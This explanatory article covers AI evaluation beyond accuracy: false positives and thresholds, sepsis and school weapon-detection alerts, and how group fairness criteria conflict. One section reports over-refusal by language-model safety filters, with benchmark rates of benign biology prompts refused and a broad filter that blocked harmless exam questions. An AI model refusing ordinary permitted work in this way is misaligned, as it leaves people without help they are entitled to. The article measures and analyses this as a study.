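# Evaluating AI beyond accuracy: false positives, embedded bias, brittleness, hallucination and uncertainty

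## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Programmers write the procedure that does the learning, but not the rules the finished program uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. In supervised learning, which is very common, people supply many examples and attach the right answer, or label, to each one, such as "pedestrian" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. The procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit the labels, and the program can then label new examples. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn largely by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. A language model that can act, for example by running code or editing a database, is called an agent.

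Many learned systems are modules in a larger system, where another component uses their output. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical self-driving car with eight computer-vision modules for perception alone. Their outputs feed other modules that merge the sensor data, locate the car and plan its path.

To judge such a system, an evaluator runs it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that the system did not learn from. Accuracy is the share of those cases the system gets right, with every error counted equally. Much of its appeal is that it is easy to compute and to compare across systems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that people tend to report with the same figure. Benchmark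 accuracy is how well a system does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy, which a buyer usually wants to know, is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because another draw of questions might have been easier or harder, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

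### The four cells

Many modules answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a payment is fraudulent. A case is positive if the true answer is yes, and the system flags a case when it answers yes. Evaluators lay out the four combinations of true answer and system answer in a table called the confusion matrix.

| | System flags the case | System does not flag it |
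|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Truly negative | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Accuracy and three more rates come out of these cells:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative cases that the system flags
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of truly positive cases that the system misses
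- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive

The false positive rate and precision both concern false alarms and are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. For a tumour detector, the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who get an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Two hypothetical tools read the same 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. Tool A misses 50 tumours but raises no false alarms, while Tool B finds every tumour but raises 50 false alarms. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate.

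| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 100 |
| False negatives | 50 | 0 |
| False positives | 0 | 50 |
| True negatives | 900 | 850 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 5.6% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 66.7% |

Tool A misses the tumour in half of the patients who have one. Tool B finds every tumour, but one in three of its alarms is false. That share would grow if tumours were rarer, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive. Which tool is better depends on how the harm of a missed tumour compares with that of a needless follow-up scan. An accuracy score weights the two errors equally, whether or not anybody intended it to. A hospital would probably choose Tool B, while a bank that freezes an account at every fraud flag might prefer a tool like Tool A.

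### Why learned systems need more than a pass rate

Smoke detectors also produce false alarms and miss fires, errors that can be counted in a confusion matrix, and engineers have long managed them. The problem particular to learned systems is that nobody has documented the conditions under which they stop working well.

In traditional engineering, each component has a written specification, and testers check the component against it. According to the 2025 National Academies report, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. For inputs the examples don't cover, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known examples should get a response between their labels. Sometimes that assumption is false. The report mentions a system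 for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear, a rule that no one had requested or documented.

More testing of the same kind would not necessarily help. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, they will also show bears in snow, and the system will pass. Testing it on photographs of bears on grass would reveal that it relies on snow, but someone has to suspect this before they can design the test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that models in the field will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

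Learning procedures tend to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in exchange for doing better on common ones. An accuracy score rewards that trade because it averages over all cases. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports comments from two members of the 2025 committee. Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers generally look at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about worst-case accuracy. George Pappas, the chair, said that researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, but a safety-critical system calls for an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

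That comparison is loose. The US aviation regulator's version of the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while a score of 95% means five wrong answers per hundred cases, and many wrong answers hurt nobody. So a module at 95% might be tolerable inside a well-designed machine, or it might be lethal. To find out which, an engineer has to know what kinds of errors it makes.

### Five questions about the other fifty cases

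Suppose a system gets 950 cases right and 50 wrong. At least five questions remain open.

Tools A and B err in opposite directions, and the false positive rate and false negative rate together show the difference.

An accuracy score doesn't show how errors are distributed between groups. If the 900 tumour-free patients are 450 men and 450 women, Tool B's 50 false alarms could be split evenly, 25 in each group, or they could all occur in women, giving a false positive rate of 11.1% for women and zero for men. The confusion matrix for all patients would be the same in both cases. Embedded bias is a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or outcomes that comes from the data, design choices or the way people interpret the output.

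Brittleness is a large loss of performance when a test is simply repeated, or when conditions or wording change in ways that should matter little. An accuracy score can miss it, because a test set might hold only one phrasing of each question or images from only one make of scanner, and a single run gives one attempt at each case. For example, two agents might each complete 80% of their tasks, but the first fails the same 20 tasks out of 100 every time, while the second has a one in five chance of failing any given task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, though a user can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent but not from the second. NIST found a similar difference in real data. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word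 problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for the table problems.

An accuracy score does not show whether a system that produces text or other content hallucinates, which means presenting as fact something that is false or that the given source does not support. If two language models each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, both score 95%, even if the first leaves the remaining 50 blank and the second makes up plausible but wrong answers. Readers can see the blanks but may not notice that the other answers are made up.

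Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, such as a probability of 0.9. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than correct ones. If they do, a person can check the low-confidence cases and leave the others alone. If a system gives 50 wrong answers and 950 correct ones, all with the same confidence, the person has to check all 1,000 or risk missing errors.

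These five properties are of three kinds. False positives and hallucinations are types of error that an evaluator can identify in a single output. Embedded bias and brittleness are patterns in errors, which appear only when someone compares many cases across groups, conditions or runs. Uncertainty concerns the confidence a system attaches to its own outputs. If a weather service gives a 60% chance of rain and it rains on 60% of such days, its stated confidence is accurate even though the forecast is mediocre. A single mistake can count under several headings. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a job applicant has hallucinated, and it may also have caused a false positive in someone's screening process. If this happens more often to applicants from one ethnic group, the mistake is also part of a bias. Adding up scores for the five properties would count such a mistake two or three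 times.

### Do the properties really come apart?

These properties are distinct only in the sense that each can change while the others stay fixed. The examples above show that this can happen, but the evidence on whether it happens often in practice is mixed.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale attempt to measure more than accuracy. Its benchmark, HELM, tested 30 language models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as question answering and summarisation. It aimed to measure seven things in each scenario: accuracy, calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent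 models shared no scenarios, so nobody could compare them even on accuracy.

In HELM's results, accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated strongly across all scenarios, which counts against treating them separately. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, since HELM scores robustness and fairness as worst-case accuracy on altered inputs (typing errors for robustness, changes of dialect for fairness). A model that cannot answer a question will seldom answer a misspelt version of it. Still, the correlation made accuracy a reasonable choice for anyone who had to pick a model on one number in 2022.

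The exceptions were large, though. On NarrativeQA, a test of reading comprehension, the accuracy of a Microsoft and Nvidia model that had ranked third fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under the perturbations. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. It got worse as accuracy improved on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, but got better on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

Those models are now four years old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 newer ones as agents on two benchmarks. To avoid the overlap built into HELM's robustness measure, they divided accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, so that only the loss counts. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly as capability increased. The study covers only two benchmarks, and its overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and the quality of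 the agents' confidence estimates, which others might reasonably weight differently. Still, the result fits the exceptions in HELM better than it fits the correlation. Accuracy is only a partial guide to the other properties, so it is a poor substitute for measuring them.

### The engineers' version

HELM came out of machine learning, and a parallel argument came from systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, building and testing complicated machines as wholes. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) starts with requirements, the stage at which engineers decide what a system must do and who does which part of it. If they assume that a learned module is more capable than it is, they leave what Cummings calls a latent functionality gap, a job that falls without warning to a person who may lack the time or means to do it. Her example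 is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and they had given the car no way to detect a distracted driver. Cummings blames the death on those two decisions, neither of which would have affected an accuracy score for the vision module.

She proposes 14 considerations for the requirements stage. For example, engineers should determine when, where and how the AI is brittle, and whether the requirements should state acceptable levels of uncertainty. She adds two qualities to the standard engineering list: auditability, which lets people inspect the data and models for bias and drift, and passive vulnerability, the risk that someone fools the system by making small changes to its surroundings. She finds no consensus on testing in industry or government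 and lists open problems (ten according to her abstract, thirteen in the text). The article is a proposal and contains no experiments. It is useful because it moves questions about brittleness and uncertainty to the start of a project, before there is a model to score.

Two National Academies reports make the same argument in official advice. The 2023 report examined testing tools developed from military pilot projects such as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing imagery. One developer's tools had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, but the committee found that such tools still only checked a model's accuracy in isolation. Two years later, the National Academies committee on safety-critical systems wrote that model evaluation usually covers only accuracy on the specific task. It called for wider criteria and research on the trade-offs among them, and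 named HELM as an initial example of both. It saw a larger gap in the testing of whole systems where people use them, and found little on this in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice.

Official guidance is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, was open for comment until October 6. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives, so each organisation still has to decide which properties matter for its system.

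## False positives, thresholds and rare events

Tools A and B, the two tumour detectors with 95% accuracy, could be the same program. Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the system flags a case. Suppose one program scores the 1,000 scans. The 50 highest scores all belong to patients with tumours, the next 100 to 50 patients with tumours and 50 without, in no particular order, and the lowest 850 to healthy patients. The hospital has Tool A if it flags only the top 50 scans, and Tool B if it lowers the threshold to flag the top 150.

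Lowering a threshold can add flags but never remove them, so misses can only fall and false alarms can only rise. Raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error together, developers need a program that ranks cases better. When a company announces fewer false positives, readers can't tell from the false positive rate alone whether it improved its program or raised the threshold and accepted more misses.

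### The ROC curve

Evaluators compare programs before choosing a threshold by trying every threshold and plotting the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, and the vertical axis shows sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags. Tool A is the point at a 0% false positive rate and 50% sensitivity, and Tool B is the point at 5.6% and 100%. A program that scores cases at random gives a diagonal line, and a perfect program's curve goes through the top left corner.

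The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For the tumour program, half of the patients with tumours score higher than all 900 healthy patients. The other half score higher than the bottom 850 and, on average, 25 of the 50 they are mixed with, for a total of 875 out of 900, or 97.2%. Averaging 100% and 97.2% gives an AUROC of about 0.986.

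Sensitivity is the share of positives that a program flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, so neither changes merely because positives become rarer. The AUROC is calculated from these two rates, which makes it convenient for comparing programs but a poor guide to how many alarms will be real.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, follows from three numbers. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Out of all cases, a share b is truly positive, and the system flags s of those. The remaining share, 1 − b, is truly negative, and the system flags f of those. Therefore:

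precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a tool with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate screens 100,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition it tests for. It correctly flags 95 of those 100 people and misses five. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 people without the condition, which is 1,998 false alarms. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 4.5%.

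The tool's accuracy is about 98.0%. A tool that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, because it would be wrong about only the 100 people who have the condition, and it would be useless. The same screening tool behaves very differently at other base rates:

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 people | False alarms per 100,000 people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84.1% |
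| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | about 2,000 | 0.5% |

Better sensitivity barely improves precision at a base rate of 0.1%. If the tool caught all 100 people, precision would rise only to 4.8%. The developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1% to make half of the alarms correct at the present sensitivity.

The ROC curve would be identical in all four rows. Any ROC curve through a point with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate has an area of at least 0.93, which most people would call excellent. Someone who saw only the area would not know that, at a base rate of 0.1%, more than 95 in 100 alarms were false.

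### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve makes the problem visible. It also covers every threshold, but plots precision against recall, so the screening tool appears at 95% recall and a dismal 4.5% precision. The area under this curve is the AUPRC. Many researchers conclude that the AUPRC is simply the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim, 167 of them without citing anybody for it. They argue that it is wrong, and their argument rests on two formulas:

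- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

Both averages are taken over thresholds t set at the scores of the positive cases, and FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t. Few cases score above a high threshold, so the division in the second formula gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. Fixing a mistake in which a negative case ranks just above a positive one improves the AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but improves the AUPRC more if the pair is near the top.

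The better measure therefore depends on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC for early cancer screening, where doctors set a low threshold and the damaging mistakes are tumours with low scores. They recommend the AUPRC for a drug company that can afford to test only its few most promising molecules and so cares about the top of the list. They also show that selecting models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that a precision-recall curve estimated from few positive cases is imprecise.

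To predict how an alarm will perform once it is switched on, a hospital needs the alarm's sensitivity and precision at the chosen threshold, which neither area under the curve provides.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a case is positive. Acting on the case costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the action is wasted if the case is negative. Doing nothing costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is cheaper when

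p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which maximises accuracy. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At that ratio, the alarms from the tool that screened 100,000 people do more harm than good as a group, because the 95 true alarms prevent 1,805 units of harm and the 1,998 false alarms cause 1,998. A higher threshold might make the tool worthwhile, since some of the people it flags are more likely to have the condition than others. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the true alarms prevent 4,750 units, and the tool is well worth having.

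The rule works only if scores are reliable probabilities, so that about one in 20 cases scored 0.05 is positive. Many programs produce scores that only rank cases. A high AUROC doesn't show that the probabilities are reliable, because halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but turn a 5% threshold into a 10% threshold on the original scores.

Applying the rule also requires estimates of the harm done by a false positive and by a missed case. These depend on the use, as they did for the hospital and the bank choosing between Tools A and B. The two harms also often fall on different people, and the formula doesn't settle how to weigh a nurse's wasted hour against a patient's life.

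### A sepsis alert in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to tolerate false alarms. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the medical-records company Epic Systems that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100.

In an early external validation of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUROC of 0.63, far below Epic's own figure. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, gives the sensitivity in that study as 33% and the precision as 12%. This means the alert missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases,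 and roughly seven in eight alerts were false.

Part of the gap came from the labels, since a false positive rate depends on how people choose to define a positive case. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers thought Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms, but they considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and of little use to doctors.

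In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using scores collected live after each site had switched to the new version. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

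| Site | Sepsis rate among analysed encounters | AUROC | Threshold score | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the first at every hospital, but at least 74% of its alerts at each one were still false. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at these hospitals, and its precision from 7% to 14%.

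MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but its alerts were less precise than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A threshold chosen at one hospital may also work poorly at another. Michigan catches 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 and would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

Precision also depends on what is being counted. The figures in the table treat each hospital encounter as one case, but the program computes a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse may want to know whether the current alert signals sepsis soon. Precision for sepsis within the next four hours was between 2% and 4%, although 26% is also accurate when counting by encounter. To find one case of sepsis occurring within 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts.

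The study may overstate how well the program performs. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct one. They point out that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which counts against a large effect. They also had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the program gives no usable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study was not designed to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the alerts save lives. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

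### Weapon detection in schools

In October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, identified student Taki Allen's bag of Doritos as a possible gun, and armed police handcuffed and searched him. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025) reports that he later told a local television station he had wondered whether he was about to die. The vendor, Omnilert, insisted that the system had "functioned as intended", according to the Education Week opinion piece *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025).

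Omnilert's claim makes more sense if the system's job is to pass anything that looks like a gun to a person who checks it. In that design the threshold should be low, and the check has to catch false alarms before anyone draws a weapon. The check didn't do that at Kenwood, and Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators after the alert. The Banner reported that the school system later said retraining was needed.

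Other false alarms followed within weeks. Police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to Hoodline (2025). In December, a school in Oviedo, Florida, locked down because a detector mistook a clarinet for a gun, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025).

These incidents show that false alarms happen and can be dangerous. We can't calculate a false positive rate from them without a count of all the harmless objects the cameras examined, and they don't show what share of real guns such systems detect. A school district should ask a vendor for both rates, measured in a working school. The rarity of real guns alone makes the task very hard. Suppose a district's cameras examine a million harmless objects for every real gun. A detector with a false positive rate of only 0.01%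 would still raise about 100 false alarms for each gun, and armed officers might respond to every one.

### Safety filters that refuse harmless requests

Language models have a similar problem with dangerous requests. The model, or a separate filter in front of it, decides whether to refuse a request. Refusing a harmless one is a false positive, usually called over-refusal.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in biology using 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of work on different targets, such as a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. The first is benign, the second borderline, and the third "dual-use", meaning that the work could serve legitimate research or a weapon. It tested 19 models available in May 2026, giving each model every prompt five times. Refusal rates for benign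 prompts ranged from 0% to 91.5%. The last column of the table is Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign ones refused. J is 1 if a model refuses all dual-use prompts and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
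| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi and DeepSeek are at opposite ends of the refusal ranking but are about equally bad at telling benign prompts from dual-use ones. Refusals of benign prompts more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Weidener and colleagues see no gain in detection to justify the increase. But the benchmark couldn't have shown a gain, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 might still be better at catching subtler or disguised requests. J also counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate research and a biologist might want an answer. The work is a company preprint, and other language models judged the responses. I would trust the large differences in refusals of benign prompts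 more than the ranking by J.

Moving a single filter's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Across models, the two error rates are almost unrelated. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly small and older ones, and found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing benign prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.7% of toxic ones, while the figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. Differences that large come from how well a model separates the two kinds of request, and changing the threshold would not have eliminated them.

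Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, which in the cost rule means a very large C_FN. The company also lowered C_FP by sending blocked questions to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests how broad the filter was at one point. The filter blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The sample is tiny, but one blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, so the filter was clearly not selecting for weapons expertise.

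In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own tests. It said the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no miss rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from letting more of both through.

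### When people stop responding

A false alarm can harm the person it concerns, as it did at Kenwood, and can change how the people who receive alarms treat the next one. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. Diligent people can develop it too. A nurse who ignores every alert from a system with 13% precision will be right 87% of the time and will have more time for other patients.

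*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, lists precision, the false positive rate, and the effect of repeated alerts on workflow and trust among the factors that determine whether a sepsis alert works. The size of that effect is harder to measure, because an experiment would have to vary the share of false alarms and record how often and how quickly staff responded to the real ones. The 2026 sepsis validation instead counted alerts and simulated a rule that silenced repeats for eight hours. The rule cut the number of alerts substantially, but precision stayed low. These results are evidence of a heavy burden on staff, but only indirect evidence that staff ignore warnings.

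If alert fatigue is strong, lowering a threshold can leave more cases without a response. Suppose a hospital's alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 90% of alerts, true and false alike. They then act on 54% of sepsis cases. The hospital lowers the threshold so that the alert catches 80%, but the extra false alarms wear staff down until they act on only 60% of alerts. They now act on 48% of sepsis cases, even though the alert is more sensitive. These numbers are invented, but a hospital can find its own by recording what staff do after each alert, before and after it moves the threshold.

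## Embedded bias and how errors differ between groups

"Bias" has at least three meanings in writing about learned systems. Statisticians call an estimate biased if its errors lean in one direction on average. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy for everyone is biased in this sense. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for unequal performance between groups, as when all 50 of Tool B's false alarms occur in women. In everyday speech, bias usually means an unjust outcome, such as a qualified applicant being rejected for a job because of her name.

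Statistical bias, unequal performance and injustice can each occur without the others. A sepsis program that overstates every patient's risk by ten points is biased only in the statistical sense. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with one accent performs unequally, which many people would call unjust if it transcribed testimony but few would if it transcribed shopping lists. Measurements can establish that errors or outcomes differ between groups, but not whether the difference is wrong, because fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

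### Where bias gets in

Cummings writes that people introduce bias when they curate and label the data, when they design the algorithm and when they interpret its output.

Selecting training data can introduce bias before anyone labels it. If a hospital trains a skin-cancer detector on data from its past patients, and few of them had dark skin, the detector has little data from which to learn what a tumour looks like on dark skin.

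The labels used to test AI can be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged doubtful labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, or each one in a sample for the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Cummings cites an average error rate of 3.4%, while the preprint gives at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. These rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the labels that the program didn't flag.

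Northcutt and colleagues found that label errors were largely systematic, and that larger models reproduced them more faithfully than smaller ones. Random errors would mostly add noise, but systematic errors could hide embedded bias. If annotators mislabel one group more often than another, a model can learn the mistake, and a test set with the same wrong labels will count it as correct. The study didn't break the errors down by groups of people, so its figures don't measure this bias.

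A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-risk algorithm that affected millions of patients. As Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *EQUITRIAGE*, it systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. If one group gets less care for the same illness, its bills are lower, and a program that predicts bills will rank its members as healthier than they are. Testing the program on more billing records would not reveal the problem, because every bill may be correct and the program may predict costs equally well for both groups.

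Using cost as the target was a design choice as well as a labelling problem. Cummings and Li (2021), in *Subjectivity in the Creation of Machine Learning Models*, built two types of model on transport data, including records of driving injuries and pedestrian deaths, and ranked the importance of the input factors in five ways. They identified twelve points at which the analyst had to make a judgement, and the results were inconsistent, so two careful analysts could explain the same deaths differently. The experiment did not compare groups of people. According to an article that Machine Learning Times (2021) reprinted from the journal *Patterns*, design affects those comparisons too, because a trained model can amplify the biases in its data and some designs do less harm than others. For instance, a model that sacrifices accuracy on rare cases can amplify bias, because members of a small group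 are often the rare cases.

Third, bias can enter through the person who reads the output. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. They showed little racial bias when they worked alone, but when a simulated AI system gave them racially biased recommendations, they mirrored its bias. Human reviewers may therefore adopt a hiring tool's bias instead of correcting it.

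### Four ways to compare groups

Suppose a system flags people in two groups. Evaluators have several criteria for comparing how it treats them, and each leaves something out.

| Criterion | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (also statistical or demographic parity) | The system flags the same share of each group | Whether it flags the right people |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | The false positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate | Whether a flag is equally trustworthy in each group |
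| Calibration within groups | In each group, about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are truly positive, and likewise for other scores | Whether truly negative people get higher scores in one group |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy is high enough even in the group where it is lowest | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms |

A company could satisfy the first criterion, equal selection rates, by interviewing the best 10% of male applicants and a random 10% of female applicants. Calibration is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. A lender could assign every member of a group that group's average risk of default, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish between individuals in the group.

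Worst-group accuracy doesn't require equality between groups, so a developer can't raise it by making the system worse for the group it serves best. *EQUITRIAGE* cites Buolamwini and Gebru's test of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, so worst-group accuracy was as low as 65.3%.

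### Why the criteria conflict

A system usually can't satisfy all of these criteria if the groups have different base rates. The simplest proof concerns precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV. Chouldechova calls it predictive parity when precision is equal across groups, so that a flag is equally trustworthy in each. The earlier formula for precision already contains the base rate. With p for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate and 1 − FNR (one minus the miss rate) for sensitivity, it becomes

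PPV = p × (1 − FNR) / [p × (1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − p)]

Solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both, and any difference in base rates produces a difference in false positive rates. Take a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3, with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
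|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Truly positive people | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 350 | 140 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| Truly negative people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A truly negative person in Group 1 is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in Group 2. To lower Group 1's false alarm rate to 7.5% at the same precision, the system would have to miss 82.5% of the positive cases in that group.

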